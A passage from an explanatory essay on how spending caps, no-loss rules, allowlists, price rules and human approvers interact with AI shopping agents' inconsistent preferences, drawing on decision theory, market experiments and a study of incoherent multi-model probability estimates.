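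Schervish and colleagues measured prices for bets, but the same division works for the headphones. Each swap loses $1 on a $41 purchase, a rate of about 2.4%. The rate is the same under every cap: the agent loses $2 on $82 of purchases under the one-time gross cap, $100 on $4,100 under the net cap, and $24 on $984 in a year of monthly budgets. The caps change how much the agent trades but not the terms it will accept.

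The choice of denominator still matters. If the shop charges a $1 exchange fee and we divide the loss by the fees, every agent that pays to trade in a circle has a loss rate of 100%. The same problem arises with a bookie who pays more than a dollar for a certain dollar. If we divide by the most he could lose, his rate is 100% whether he overpays by a cent or by 50 cents, because he is certain to lose that amount. Dividing by the face value gives a rate that rises with the overpayment. For comparing shopping agents, the value of the goods is likewise a better denominator than the fees.

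Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, apply a similar idea to models that update their predictions as data arrive. They call such a model coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after the next data. If the two differ, a bettor can exploit the gap. When the model cannot lose more than it has, the largest share of its initial wealth that a bettor can be sure of taking is

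D / (1 + D),

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two predictions give to any event. Suppose a model now gives rain a 60% chance but expects its next forecast to average 50%. Then D is 0.1, and the bettor can take about 9.1% of the model's wealth. That is $9.09 from a model with $100 and $90.91 from a model with $1,000. Giving the model less money reduces the loss but leaves its forecasts just as inconsistent.

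*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a test of language models' probability judgments, avoids the problem by checking only whether a guaranteed loss exists, since anyone who can force a small loss can force a larger one by raising the stakes. Another option is to limit the stakes. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) cites a proof by De Bona and Finger that, when each stake has a fixed limit, the largest sure loss equals a measure of how far the prices are from the nearest coherent ones. The dollar loss under a limit therefore does measure inconsistency, provided that every agent in the comparison faces the same limit. If a principal halves her agent's budget, she changes the limit, so a smaller loss afterward is not evidence that the agent has become more consistent.

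### Random traders and a no-loss rule

A different kind of rule would block any trade that loses money on its own. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) imposed such a rule on traders with no strategy to test how much it can achieve.

*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes Gode and Sunder's experiment. Each market had 12 traders, divided into buyers and sellers. Buyers had a value for each unit and earned that value minus the price. Sellers had a cost for each unit and earned the price minus that cost. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers can bid and sellers can name prices at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid meets or exceeds a seller's price. Gode and Sunder replaced the human traders with programs that picked whole-number prices at random from 1 to 200. The "unconstrained" programs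 could pick any of these prices, even at a loss. The "constrained" programs could not pick a price above a buyer's value or below a seller's cost. Business students traded in the same five markets for comparison.

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total gains divided by the largest total gains possible. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the averages, in percent:

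| Market | Random, unconstrained | Random, no-loss rule | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

The no-loss rule raised efficiency in every market and doubled it in the fourth. In the fifth, random traders under the rule did better than the students. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that the random traders' strategy took one line of code, and that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug, which they assumed had produced the result.

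Gode and Sunder called the rule a budget constraint and concluded that the market's structure, not the traders' intelligence or motives, produced most of the efficiency. If they were right, this would be strong evidence that outside rules can make up for a disorderly agent. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat reject the label. A real budget constraint stops a buyer from bidding more money than she has, while Gode and Sunder's rule stops her from bidding more than the good is worth to her. The two coincide only if she brings no more money than the good is worth to her, and there is no reason for a market to require this. To enforce the rule, the organizers would have to ask buyers what the good is worth to them, search them for extra cash and confiscate it.

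The difference is clearest when a buyer wants two units. Suppose the first is worth $100 to her and the second $60. A total budget of $160 would let her pay $150 for the first and lose $50 on it. To prevent that, the rule has to compare each price with the value of that unit. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the rule is the same as individual rationality, where a trader accepts only trades that leave it no worse off. On their reading, the experiment shows that this much rationality is necessary.

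Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, also doubts that the rule is a budget constraint, but she shows that the auction contributes too. In her example, five buyers value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If each buyer trades with the seller whose cost is 1 below the buyer's value, every trade gains 1 and nobody loses, but the total gain is only 5, while the best pairing would yield 15. The double auction does better because it gives priority to the highest bids and the lowest offers.

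Researchers also disagree about prices. Gode and Sunder reported that prices moved toward equilibrium, the level at which supply equals demand. When Gjerstad and Shachat simulated the random traders, prices typically varied about five times as much as they did among people. Cliff and Bruten found in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. This dispute matters less for money pumps, because a buyer can avoid losses even if prices never settle.

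Sunder still describes the no-loss condition as almost indistinguishable from the budget constraints that markets impose. Gjerstad and Shachat have the better argument, because a payment system can enforce a budget using the account balance, whereas enforcing a no-loss rule also requires information about what things are worth.

### Why a no-loss rule does more than a cap

Suppose the principal records a dollar value v for each pair of headphones, and a guardrail permits a swap only if

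v(new pair) − v(old pair) ≥ net price of the swap.

Around the full cycle, the changes in value cancel out:

[v(B) − v(A)] + [v(C) − v(B)] + [v(A) − v(C)] = 0.

The three net prices add up to $3. The changes in value cannot all be at least as large as the prices, so the rule must block at least one swap, whatever values she recorded. If she values A at $80, B at $84 and C at $90, the rule permits the swaps from A to B and from B to C but blocks the one from C to A. She pays $2 for a pair worth $10 more to her. If she values all three at $80, the rule blocks the first swap.

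The same reasoning covers any series of swaps. By her recorded values, she always gains at least as much as she pays, so the shop cannot lead her into a loss however many swaps it offers, even if her budget is renewed. The rule also defeats the Upfront Money Pump, in which the agent pays $1 to keep a pair it already owns, because that payment brings no gain in value. Every spending cap considered above would allow it.

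The rule has to cover both the sale and the purchase in a swap. If she values each pair at $80, a rule against paying more than that would permit every $41 purchase. Her loss comes from selling an $80 pair for $40. Gode and Sunder's traders didn't face this problem, because each only bought or only sold.

The values must also come from a source other than the model's pairwise preferences. Under those preferences, every swap in the cycle is worth more than $1, so a rule that used them to judge each trade would block nothing. Any fixed list of values would stop the cycle, because it gives each pair a single number, and numbers cannot be ranked in a circle. The guardrail therefore supplies the consistency that the model lacks, which supports Gjerstad and Shachat's view that much of the rationality in Gode and Sunder's result lies in the no-loss constraint.

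Their objection about enforcement is weaker here. A market would have to extract a buyer's values from her, but a principal has good reason to tell her own payment system what things are worth to her. In practice, the constraints Eco lists for AP2 do not include such values. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, observes that permissions still center on price limits, timing and product details, and argues that mandates should also record the user's priorities and acceptable trade-offs. A no-loss rule would need similar information in numerical form.

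The recorded values can be approximate. If each is within $5 of what the pair is really worth to her, she can lose at most $10 over any number of swaps, as long as the recorded and true values stay the same. A cap is still a useful backstop for purchases, where one bad valuation could cost her much more. She also has reason to keep the values private. A shop that knew she valued a pair at $80 could charge $79.99, and the rule would allow the purchase even if another shop sold the same pair for $60.

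The rule also doesn't make the composite coherent. With values of $80, $84 and $90, it blocks only one swap that the model would otherwise make, the one from C to A, so the composite's choices are as intransitive as they were under the ban on that swap. But the shop still can't use any series of swaps to leave the principal worse off by her recorded values.

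## Allowlists and selection rules: breaking cycles and creating them

The no-loss rule requires the principal to put a dollar value on everything her agent might buy. With an allowlist, she only has to decide which items to permit. The guardrail removes any offered item that is not on the list, and the model then picks its favorite from the rest.

### Dropping items and dropping trades

An allowlist that includes all three pairs of headphones leaves the model's cycle intact. Omitting any one pair breaks the cycle, but the result depends on which pair. Suppose the principal owns A, each exchange costs $1 and the model does not look ahead. If the list omits A, the model pays $2 to reach C and cannot exchange it for A. If the list omits C, the model pays $1 for B and stops. If the list omits B, the only exchange available is A for C, which the model declines, so the principal keeps A and all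 her money.

With more items, an allowlist removes every cycle only if each cycle loses at least one item. Suppose the shop also stocks D and E, and the model prefers D to C, E to D and C to E. The shop offers only the six exchanges in this cycle and the cycle of A, B and C. A list that omits only A still lets the shop lead the model from C to D to E and back to C. Omitting C breaks both cycles, because C belongs to both.

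The list could instead name permitted trades. To break every cycle, it would have to leave out at least one trade from each. The two cycles share an item but no trade, so the principal would have to ban two of the six trades, but all five pairs would remain available.

A list of permitted items makes the composite's choices more consistent than a list of trades does. Banning only the swap of C for A left the composite's choices intransitive. But suppose the model strictly prefers one item in every pair, and the permitted items contain no cycle. If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it must also prefer X to Z, because preferring Z to X would create a cycle. Its choices among the permitted items therefore follow a single ranking. A fixed list of items also cannot make a consistent model inconsistent, because whether an item is permitted doesn't depend on what else the shop offers.

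The list has to stay fixed. Suppose it names A and B on Monday, B and C on Tuesday, and A and C on Wednesday. No single list contains a cycle, but the model can make one swap each day and be back at A by Wednesday with $3 less. A list of shops, like the principal's original allowlist, may not help either. If one permitted shop stocks all three pairs, the cycle is still available.

### Why the smallest removal is hard to find

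A list with only one item has no cycles, but it is nearly useless, so the principal would want to remove as little as possible. Computer scientists represent this problem as a graph, with a point for each item and an arrow from each item to every item the model would swap it for. A *feedback vertex set* is a set of points (items) whose removal leaves no cycles, and a *feedback arc set* is a set of arrows (trades) whose removal does the same.

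Finding the smallest set of either kind is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of items grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Faster Exact and Parameterized Algorithm for Feedback Vertex Set in Bipartite Tournaments* (2024) notes that feedback vertex set was one of the first problems proved NP-hard. The problem is hard because cycles overlap, so the best item to drop from one cycle depends on which items are dropped from the others. With 20 items, a computer could check all of the roughly one million possible allowlists, but with 100 items there are more than 10^30.

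Finding a nearly smallest set is also hard. For graphs in general, the best algorithm cited in the same paper may remove too many items, by a factor that grows with the size of the catalog. *Hardness of Vertex Deletion and Project Scheduling* (Svensson, 2012) shows that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within any fixed multiple of the smallest one's size. The conjecture is that approximate solutions to a certain kind of constraint puzzle are hard to find. Without assuming it, researchers could rule out only guarantees better than 1.36 times the smallest size, according to *Inapproximability of H-Transversal/Packing* (2015).

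The problem is easier if the model strictly prefers one item in every pair. *A 7/3-Approximation for Feedback Vertex Sets in Tournaments* (Mnich, 2015) describes a simple method for this case, which is to find a cycle of three items, drop all three, and repeat until no such cycle remains. This removes every cycle, because if any cycle exists, so does one of three items. Any list without cycles must omit at least one item from each three-item cycle, so the method drops at most three times as many items as necessary. Mnich's own algorithm reduces that factor to 7/3 and accepts weights, so the principal could give more weight to the items she most wants to keep.

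Even an exact answer may be feasible if few items must be removed. *Faster Exact and Parameterized Algorithm* builds on an earlier algorithm by the same researchers. The earlier algorithm's running time grows by a factor of about 1.62 for each item removed, and only moderately with the size of the catalog. For 20 removals, the combined factor is about 15,000, which a computer can handle easily.

A rough method for choosing which trades to permit takes almost no computation. In any ordering of the items, each trade the model would make goes either up or down. Every cycle includes trades in both directions, so a guardrail that permits only whichever direction has more trades removes every cycle and keeps at least half the trades.

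Finding out what the model prefers may be harder than computing the list. A catalog of 100 items has 4,950 pairs to test, and the next version of the model may rank them differently. The no-loss rule avoids this problem because it uses the principal's values and works whatever the model prefers.

### A price rule that creates a cycle

Suppose the principal switches to a consistent model that always picks the highest-quality offer available. To keep it from overspending, she adds a guardrail that rejects any offer costing over $10 more than the cheapest one. A costs $10, B costs $18 and C costs $26, and quality rises with price.

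| On offer | Rejected by the rule | Bought |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Nothing | B |
| B and C | Nothing | C |
| A and C | C, which is $16 dearer than A | A |
| A, B and C | C, which is $16 dearer than A | B |

The composite chooses B over A, C over B and A over C. This is the same cycle as before, but now the model has a consistent ranking of C over B over A. The rule creates the cycle because it permits C when the alternative is B and rejects C when the alternative is A. A fixed allowlist would treat C the same way whatever the alternative.

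The composite's choices form a cycle only when the limit is at least $8 but less than $16. With a lower limit, the composite would always buy the cheapest pair on offer, and with a higher one, it would always buy the best. The principal could therefore create a cycle by raising or lowering a limit into that range.

### Could a shop profit from it?

The choices in the table are separate purchases, and a shop cannot run a money pump on a buyer who makes one purchase and leaves. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, considers Mr. S., who has cyclic preferences among three options and chooses once from all three. Nobody offers him swaps, so nobody can exploit him. Levy argues that he is still irrational because, whatever he chooses, he prefers something else. This argument does not apply to the composite, because the model prefers no other option to C and the rule has no preferences.

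To exploit the composite, the shop needs a way to make it choose again. Suppose customers can change an order until it ships, for a $1 fee, and the guardrail applies the $10 rule to the current order and the new offer together. The principal has ordered A. The shop controls which other pair the agent sees:

| Current order | Shop offers | Rule rejects | New order | Principal pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
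| A | B | Nothing | B | $8 + $1 |
| B | C | Nothing | C | $8 + $1 |
| C | A | C | A | $1, and gets $16 back |

She pays $18, gets a net $15 back and has the same order as before, so she has lost $3. The shop can then start again, and it could also charge more. Even if the rule counts each fee as part of the new pair's price, it would allow fees of $2, $2 and $5, for a loss of $9 per circle.

Small changes to the system would stop this pump. If the rule covers only new purchases, it cannot cancel an order for C, and the model keeps C because it is the best pair. If A stays visible throughout, the rule rejects C from the start and the composite settles on B. These cases fit a result in *On money pumps* (2001), which shows that behavior can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. A cycle in the composite's choices is therefore a reason to check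 how the shop can present its offers, but it does not prove that anyone can exploit the cycle.

Foresight helps the model only partly. If it knows that the shop will offer A last, it stops at B, since moving to C would lead to A. But suppose it already has an order for C, and the shop announces that A will go on sale tomorrow unless the customer pays $1 to ship C today. The model pays, because otherwise the rule will cancel its order. As in Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, the payment secures only what the principal already had. But here the agent has consistent preferences and is planning around an inconsistent rule.

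The shop can also gain without any exchanges. If it stocks all three pairs but hides A, the composite buys C for $26 instead of B for $18. If it shows one pair at a time, that pair is always the cheapest on offer, so the rule never rejects anything. The rule is weak in both cases because the seller supplies its benchmark price. The principal could instead set a fixed ceiling of $20. While prices stay the same, the ceiling works like an allowlist of A and B. This removes the cycle, but the agent buys nothing if C is the only pair in stock.

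### Shortlist methods

Choices like these follow what economists call a *rational shortlist method*, which Manzini and Mariotti (2007) introduced in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*. A decision-maker applies two criteria in a fixed order. The first eliminates every option that another available option beats, and the second picks one option from the resulting shortlist. The $10 rule eliminates any pair that costs over $10 more than another available pair, and the model then chooses the remaining pair it ranks highest in quality.

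Manzini and Mariotti were trying to explain cycles in human choices. In one experiment they cite, 64% of subjects chose in a cycle at least once among three options. They give the example of a commuter who first rejects any route with more traffic than another available route, then takes the shortest of the rest. Route B has less traffic than route C, but the commuter finds the other traffic comparisons too hard to make. C is shorter than A, and A is shorter than B. The commuter therefore takes A over B, B over C and C over A, even though traffic and length are both ordinary things to care about.

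They prove that a set of choices could have come from a shortlist method if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **Expansion.** If the decision-maker chooses an option from each of two menus, it also chooses that option from the two menus combined.
- **Weak WARP.** Suppose the decision-maker chooses x over y when only those two are available, and also chooses x from a larger menu that includes y. Then it does not choose y from any menu in between, meaning one that contains both x and y and otherwise only items from the larger menu.

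The second condition, Weak WARP, weakens the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP). Under WARP, an agent that has chosen x when y was available never chooses y when x is available. The $10 rule violates WARP because the composite buys C when B is available but buys B when A is added. Weak WARP allows such reversals if something on the menu could explain them. Manzini and Mariotti illustrate it with a diner who chooses steak over fish, both when those are the only dishes and when the menu also has many pizzas. If none of those pizzas gave the diner a reason to reject steak, a smaller selection of them cannot either.

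Every shortlist method meets both conditions. If an option wins on two menus, nothing on either menu eliminates it, so it makes the shortlist for the combined menu. Any rival on that shortlist was also on the shortlist for one of the original menus, where it failed to win. Similarly, if nothing on a large menu eliminates x, nothing on a smaller part of that menu does, so x makes the shortlist there too and y still cannot beat it.

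The converse is harder to prove. An earlier version of the paper, *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (2005), explains it informally. The composite buys B from the full menu even though it would choose C over B in a pair, so something on the menu must have eliminated C in the first round. A can do this, because the composite never buys C when A is available. The two conditions guarantee that such an item always exists. Suppose there were no such item. Then for every other item on the menu, the composite would buy C from some menu containing that item. By Expansion, it would also buy C from all those menus combined. Since it chooses C over B in a pair, Weak WARP would then rule out buying B from the original menu, but the composite did buy B from it.

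Some plausible purchasing rules fail these conditions. *Choice by Rejection* (2021) studies a procedure that first rejects the worst options by one criterion and then picks the best of the rest by another. Suppose a guardrail rejects the most expensive offer and a model then picks the highest-quality offer that remains. Given two offers, the composite always buys the cheaper one, so A, the cheapest of three, beats both B and C. Given all three, the guardrail rejects C, the most expensive, and the model buys B because its quality is higher than A's. This violates Expansion, and no shortlist method can reproduce it. The pairwise choices contain no cycle, but the shop can sell B instead of A by also offering C.

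Manzini and Mariotti also allow procedures that apply more than two criteria in a fixed order, much like an agent whose proposals pass through several guardrails in turn. They prove that if such a procedure violates WARP, its pairwise choices must contain a cycle. An auditor could therefore test the agent and its guardrails together using only pairs of offers, provided every layer works by letting one available option eliminate another. The rule that throws out the most expensive offer doesn't work this way, so testing pairs would miss the inconsistency it creates.

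### Cycles with consistent criteria

In a shortlist method as Manzini and Mariotti define it, the first criterion need not be transitive, and the second can contain a cycle. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice with Transitive Rationales* (Au and Kawai, 2011) shows that choices can still cycle when the first criterion is transitive and the second is a complete, transitive ranking. In its first example, which has the same structure as the $10 rule, one option eliminates another, the eliminated option is the best by the second criterion, and a third option ranks between them. A purchasing rule and a model can therefore each pass a consistency check and still produce cyclic choices when combined.

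A first criterion that makes more eliminations does not necessarily create more cycles. Au and Kawai compare two decision-makers who rank four options identically but whose first criteria make two and three eliminations. Both produce two cycles of three options and one cycle of four.

Au and Kawai also show how to infer the preferences behind such choices. If the composite chooses x over y in a pair, either the first criterion eliminated y or the ranking put x higher. If the first criterion eliminates y whenever x is available, removing y from a menu that contains x never changes the choice. So if removing y does change the choice from a menu containing x, the ranking must put x above y.

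The $10 rule passes this test. Removing A from the full menu changes the purchase from B to C, so the ranking puts B above A. Removing B changes the purchase to A, so the ranking puts C above B. Removing C changes nothing, which suggests that A beat C only because the rule eliminated C. The recovered ranking is C over B over A, which matches the model's actual ranking. Au and Kawai prove that a shortlist method can have orderly criteria if and only if the preferences recovered this way never form a cycle. In this example, only one combination of an orderly rule and an orderly ranking fits the four choices.

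But this inference assumes that the model is consistent. Manzini and Mariotti give a different recipe that doesn't need this assumption. Under the first criterion, option X eliminates option Y if the composite never chooses Y when X is available. The second criterion follows the pairwise choices. Applied to the $10 rule, the recipe makes A eliminate C and B eliminate A, and it attributes the cyclic preferences to the model. This account reproduces all four purchases but is wrong about both the rule and the model.

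### When specialists' probabilities do not fit together

Combining consistent parts can cause the same problem with beliefs. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, studies AI agents that split a question among several models and combine their answers. If one model gives the Republican a 60% chance of winning an election and another gives the Democrat 60%, each estimate is reasonable alone, but they add up to 120%.

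Kotawala's main theorem covers systems in which each question belongs to one component and the system copies that component's answer. In these systems, coherent components guarantee a coherent whole if and only if no logical relation between components restricts the answers further. If one component forecasts rain in Paris and another forecasts a football match, any two probabilities are compatible. But if the components forecast rival candidates' chances in the same election, some individually coherent answers will conflict. The theorem proves that such conflicts are possible, but how common they are is an empirical question.

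In the worst example from a test of 100 questions, four specialists considered which kind of AI startup would have the largest US stock market launch of 2026. Each saw only one of four categories and gave these probabilities:

| Category | Original probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 0.39 | 0.015 |
| Model labs | 0.73 | 0.355 |
| Applications | 0.67 | 0.295 |
| Other | 0.71 | 0.335 |
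| Total | 2.50 | 1.00 |

The categories cover every possibility and only one can win, so the probabilities should add up to 1. If the agent were willing to buy, at these prices, a ticket on each category that pays $1 if that category wins, it would pay $2.50 and collect $1, a sure loss of $1.50.

The larger experiment had 1,876 test cases, drawn from an existing set of consistency checks and from the prediction market Polymarket. Kotawala randomly assigned each question in a case to one of four smaller models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Before mixing the answers, Kotawala adjusted each model's answers to make them coherent, so any conflict came from the mixing. The combined answers were incoherent in 94% of cases where the probabilities of several outcomes had to add up to 1, and in 66% of cases with a statement and its negation. The rates were 43% for "or" statements and 33% for "and"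 statements.

Differences between the models explain only part of this. When Kotawala used four runs of one model, 22% to 60% of the average discrepancy remained, depending on the type of question. Stronger models reduced the size of the conflicts but not their frequency. A panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both since overtaken, was incoherent in 98% of the Polymarket cases, although the average discrepancy fell by 39%.

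These cases mostly simulate an agent, using random assignments in place of a planner. In a small test where a model chose the specialists itself, the discrepancy was about half as large, but it still appeared in all 20 questions. A stronger planner that could consult the specialists more than once removed the discrepancy in all 200 of its trials, using nearly seven calls per outcome. So a sufficiently capable system can produce coherent answers without outside correction, but it needs extra calls to do so.

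### Correcting the combined answer

Kotawala's less demanding solution is a layer outside the models that uses projection: it replaces the combined probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, meaning those that minimize the sum of the squared changes. When the probabilities should add up to 1, the layer usually subtracts an equal share of the excess from each. In the startup example, the excess is 1.50, so it subtracts 0.375 from each of the four probabilities.

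The correction takes about a millisecond and needs no further model calls. Cyclic preferences have no equally convenient correction. The nearest ranking is the one that reverses the fewest pairwise choices, and finding it is the feedback arc set problem again. For small groups of questions like Kotawala's, finding the nearest coherent probabilities is much easier, because any average of two coherent sets of probabilities is also coherent.

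If the true probabilities obey the relations that the layer enforces, projection cannot increase the answers' total squared distance from them, but the corrected answers may still be inaccurate. Infrastructure falls to 1.5% in the example only because its specialist gave the lowest number, and that specialist may have been the only one with a sensible estimate.

Kotawala tested the correction by simulating 1,770 bets on questions with known answers. In the main simulation, the bettor divided a budget among the outcomes in proportion to the agent's probabilities. Using the corrected probabilities increased the average logarithm of the payoff by 0.115, equivalent to about 12% more money per bet. Almost all the improvement came from the half of the cases with the largest discrepancies.

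When the bettors used strategies that already turned the agent's numbers into coherent probabilities, correcting the numbers beforehand added little. The gain fell to 0.006, or about 0.6%, and the uncertainty range included zero. In a composite, the layer would likewise add little if a later step normalized the probabilities before spending money.

Even the larger gain, 0.115, reflects a better division of the money rather than protection from a sure loss. In the startup example, a proportional bettor would put 15.6% of the budget on infrastructure using the original numbers and 1.5% using the corrected ones. Either way, the bets use the whole budget and one of them wins. A sure loss arises only if the agent trades at its quoted probabilities. Kotawala estimates this exposure at about 13 cents per case for $1 contracts, and projection reduces it to almost zero.

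The layer can do this only if someone specifies in advance which components answer the same question, which outcomes exclude each other and which sets of outcomes cover every possibility. Unless the four startup categories are specified as alternatives, a total of 2.50 is not a warning sign, since four unrelated events can each be likely. Wrong information can also make the estimates worse. On the "or" questions, the correction slightly increased the average error, which Kotawala attributes to a few cases whose recorded outcomes broke the assumed relation.

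Kotawala also asked another model to reconcile the specialists' answers. This reduced the average discrepancy from 0.214 to 0.028 but made 7 of 100 cases worse. Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison favors projection, because the layer received the relations explicitly while the model had to infer them from text. A system can supply these relations automatically when its components fill in forms with defined fields. When the components exchange free-form text, someone must first work out which of their claims are related, and Kotawala leaves that problem open.

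## Approval rules: vetoes and memory of earlier offers

An allowlist fixes in advance which items or trades the agent may consider. Under an approval rule, the approver judges each proposal as it arrives and can compare the offer with what the principal already has. If the approver compares them consistently every time, no shop can money-pump the composite of model and approver, whatever the model's preferences.

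### A consistent approver

Suppose an approver, who may be a person or a second system, ranks situations. A situation is a pair of headphones together with the total spent so far, including fees. The ranking has no cycles, and the same pair always ranks lower when more has been spent. The approver accepts a trade only if it leads to a situation that ranks strictly higher.

S₀ is the starting situation, and Sₙ is the situation after n trades. The approver accepted every trade, so S₁ ranks above S₀, S₂ above S₁, and so on up to Sₙ. If the trades had brought the principal back to her original pair with less money, S₀ would also rank above Sₙ. The ranking would then contain a cycle, but we assumed that it has none. The composite therefore cannot accept a series of trades that leaves the principal with her original pair and less money.

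The proof doesn't mention the model's preferences. Those preferences determine which trades the model proposes, and so which improvements the principal gets, but no series of improvements can leave her with a worse version of what she started with.

The no-loss rule is a special case in which the approver ranks situations by dollar value minus money spent. In general, the approver needs no dollar values and can leave some pairs of headphones unranked. If she cannot decide between two pairs, the trade is not a clear improvement, so she keeps what she has. Mandler (2025) likewise argues in *The Rationality of Choice* that decision-makers with incomplete preferences or intransitive choices can still avoid harm by keeping the status quo until someone offers an unambiguous improvement.

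An approver who blocks only trades that make things worse has no such protection. If she cannot rank A against B, she might accept a free swap of A for B and then pay $1 to swap back, just as the agent with the Fabergé egg could end up with the same egg and one dollar less.

An approver who insists on improvements can also miss a better option. Suppose the shop will give D for A, and another customer would give C for D. If the approver ranks D below A, she blocks the first swap and never gets C, even if C is her favorite.

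### When some trades escape review

The proof requires the approver to check every executed trade, but many approval rules exempt small payments. If the principal reviews only payments of $10 or more, she never sees a $1 exchange fee, and the money pump runs as if there were no approver.

She could instead ask to review a trade whenever unreviewed spending would reach $10. Suppose she ranks C over B over A, with each step worth more than $1 to her, and the model accepts every swap without looking ahead. The first nine swaps take the model around the cycle three times, back to A. The tenth would exchange A for B, which she considers an improvement, so she approves it and the count starts again. The twentieth would exchange B for C, and she approves that too. The thirtieth, from C to A, is the first request that looks wrong to her. By then she has spent $29 to get from A to C, which would have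 cost $2 if she had reviewed every swap.

She would do better to compare each proposal with her position at the last review. At the tenth swap, she would then compare B with $10 spent to A with nothing spent. If B is worth only $4 more to her than A, she refuses, and her loss stops at $9.

The proof also fails if trades are approved by default, for example when the approver hasn't responded within an hour. The composite then executes trades that nobody has compared with any alternative. If silence counts as refusal instead, an approver who ignores her phone misses some good trades but never makes a bad one.

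Suppose silence counts as consent, and the principal has a 10% chance of reading each request. When she reads one, she sees what is happening and cancels the agent's card. The expected number of trades before she stops the series is

(1 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 9.

At $1 per trade, she loses $9 on average. The shop has a 73% chance of completing at least one circle (0.9³) and a 4% chance of completing at least ten (0.9³⁰). If she reads a fifth of the requests instead of a tenth, her average loss falls to $4. If she still reads a tenth but caps her net loss at $20, her average loss would fall only to about $7.90, but the cap would stop the 11% of series that would otherwise run past 20 trades.

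These figures assume that rejecting one request ends the whole series. If she rejects only the request she reads, the shop can repeat the offer, and 90 of every 100 offers still go through. The figures also assume that her attention doesn't fade. If her chance of reading a request starts at 10% and halves with each request, there is an 81% chance that she never stops the series.

### What two vetoes cost

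Even with perfect review, the model and the approver can miss gains that they both want. If the model proposes only trades it prefers and the approver accepts only trades she prefers, each has a veto. The composite's preferences are then incomplete, because it will not trade in either direction between two options that the model and the approver rank differently.

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell illustrate this with two people, John and David, who share a pizza. Both like sausage best and cheese least. From best to worst, John ranks the other three toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, while David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. They change pizzas only if both want to.

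Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza. John vetoes a swap for anchovy, and if they had anchovy, David would veto a swap for pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. No utility function fits this behavior. If refusing to trade meant indifference, mushroom would be as good as anchovy and anchovy as good as pepperoni, so mushroom would be as good as pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni.

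Wentworth once used this kind of committee as an example of a system that nobody can exploit but that doesn't maximize utility. He and Lorell later argued that the committee would not stay that way, because John and David would both gain from a contract. Under it, John would stop vetoing the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would stop vetoing the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they would then rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

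Whether David should sign depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose they start with mushroom on 30 days out of 100 and with anchovy on the other 70, and each day they can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. If both vetoes are in place, they keep the pizza they start with. Without either veto, they eat pepperoni every day, so David gets something he likes better than mushroom on 30 days but loses the anchovy he prefers on 70.

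Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing the contract. John would give up his veto for certain, and a single random draw would give David a 30% chance of losing his. If David loses it, they eat pepperoni on all 100 days. Otherwise, they eat anchovy on all 100. On average, they eat pepperoni on 30 days and anchovy on 70, so pepperoni has replaced mushroom and the expected amount of anchovy is the same. Both gain in expectation, but there is a 70% chance that John gets anchovy every day and is worse off than he would have been without the contract.

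They generalize this to any system that prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. They argue that such a system can always gain by randomly filling in some missing preferences, so it will tend to make contracts or commitments that complete them. Once no such gain remains, a utility function can describe its choices. They acknowledge that the argument assumes both parties expect the same offers, and some readers added that contracts can be costly to arrange.

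Suppose the model has David's tastes and the approver has John's. If the approver is a person, she could promise to accept anchovy, provided that the model then proposes pepperoni. If the approver is a fixed rule, it cannot promise anything or gain from a bargain. Only the principal can change the rule, and she can also change the model's instructions, so she would effectively make any agreement for both sides. But she has no obvious reason to compensate the model for losing anchovy, and she could just tell it to propose pepperoni.

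A package deal could make the contract unnecessary. If the shop commits to both swaps at once, the proposal is to exchange mushroom for pepperoni, and both the model and the approver prefer pepperoni. The approver can't see this gain on a screen that shows one swap at a time.

### Looking ahead

Thornley, who disputes that capable agents must have complete preferences, replied that John and David lose out because they decide whether to veto each swap as if no other would follow. If they know that they will be offered pepperoni after anchovy, they can see that each of them does better by taking both swaps than by keeping mushroom.

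He proposes that John and David compare whole plans instead. They reject a plan if both of them rank another available plan at least as high and at least one of them ranks it higher. They choose freely among the plans that remain. They therefore accept anchovy, and may then keep it or take pepperoni. They never end up with mushroom, yet they still have no joint preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

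Wentworth objected that real agents don't know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that agents can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a pepperoni offer, and John and David would accept it one time in five. Taking anchovy then gives a 10% chance of pepperoni and a 90% chance of anchovy. John may well prefer mushroom to that gamble, and if he does, keeping mushroom is not a mistake.

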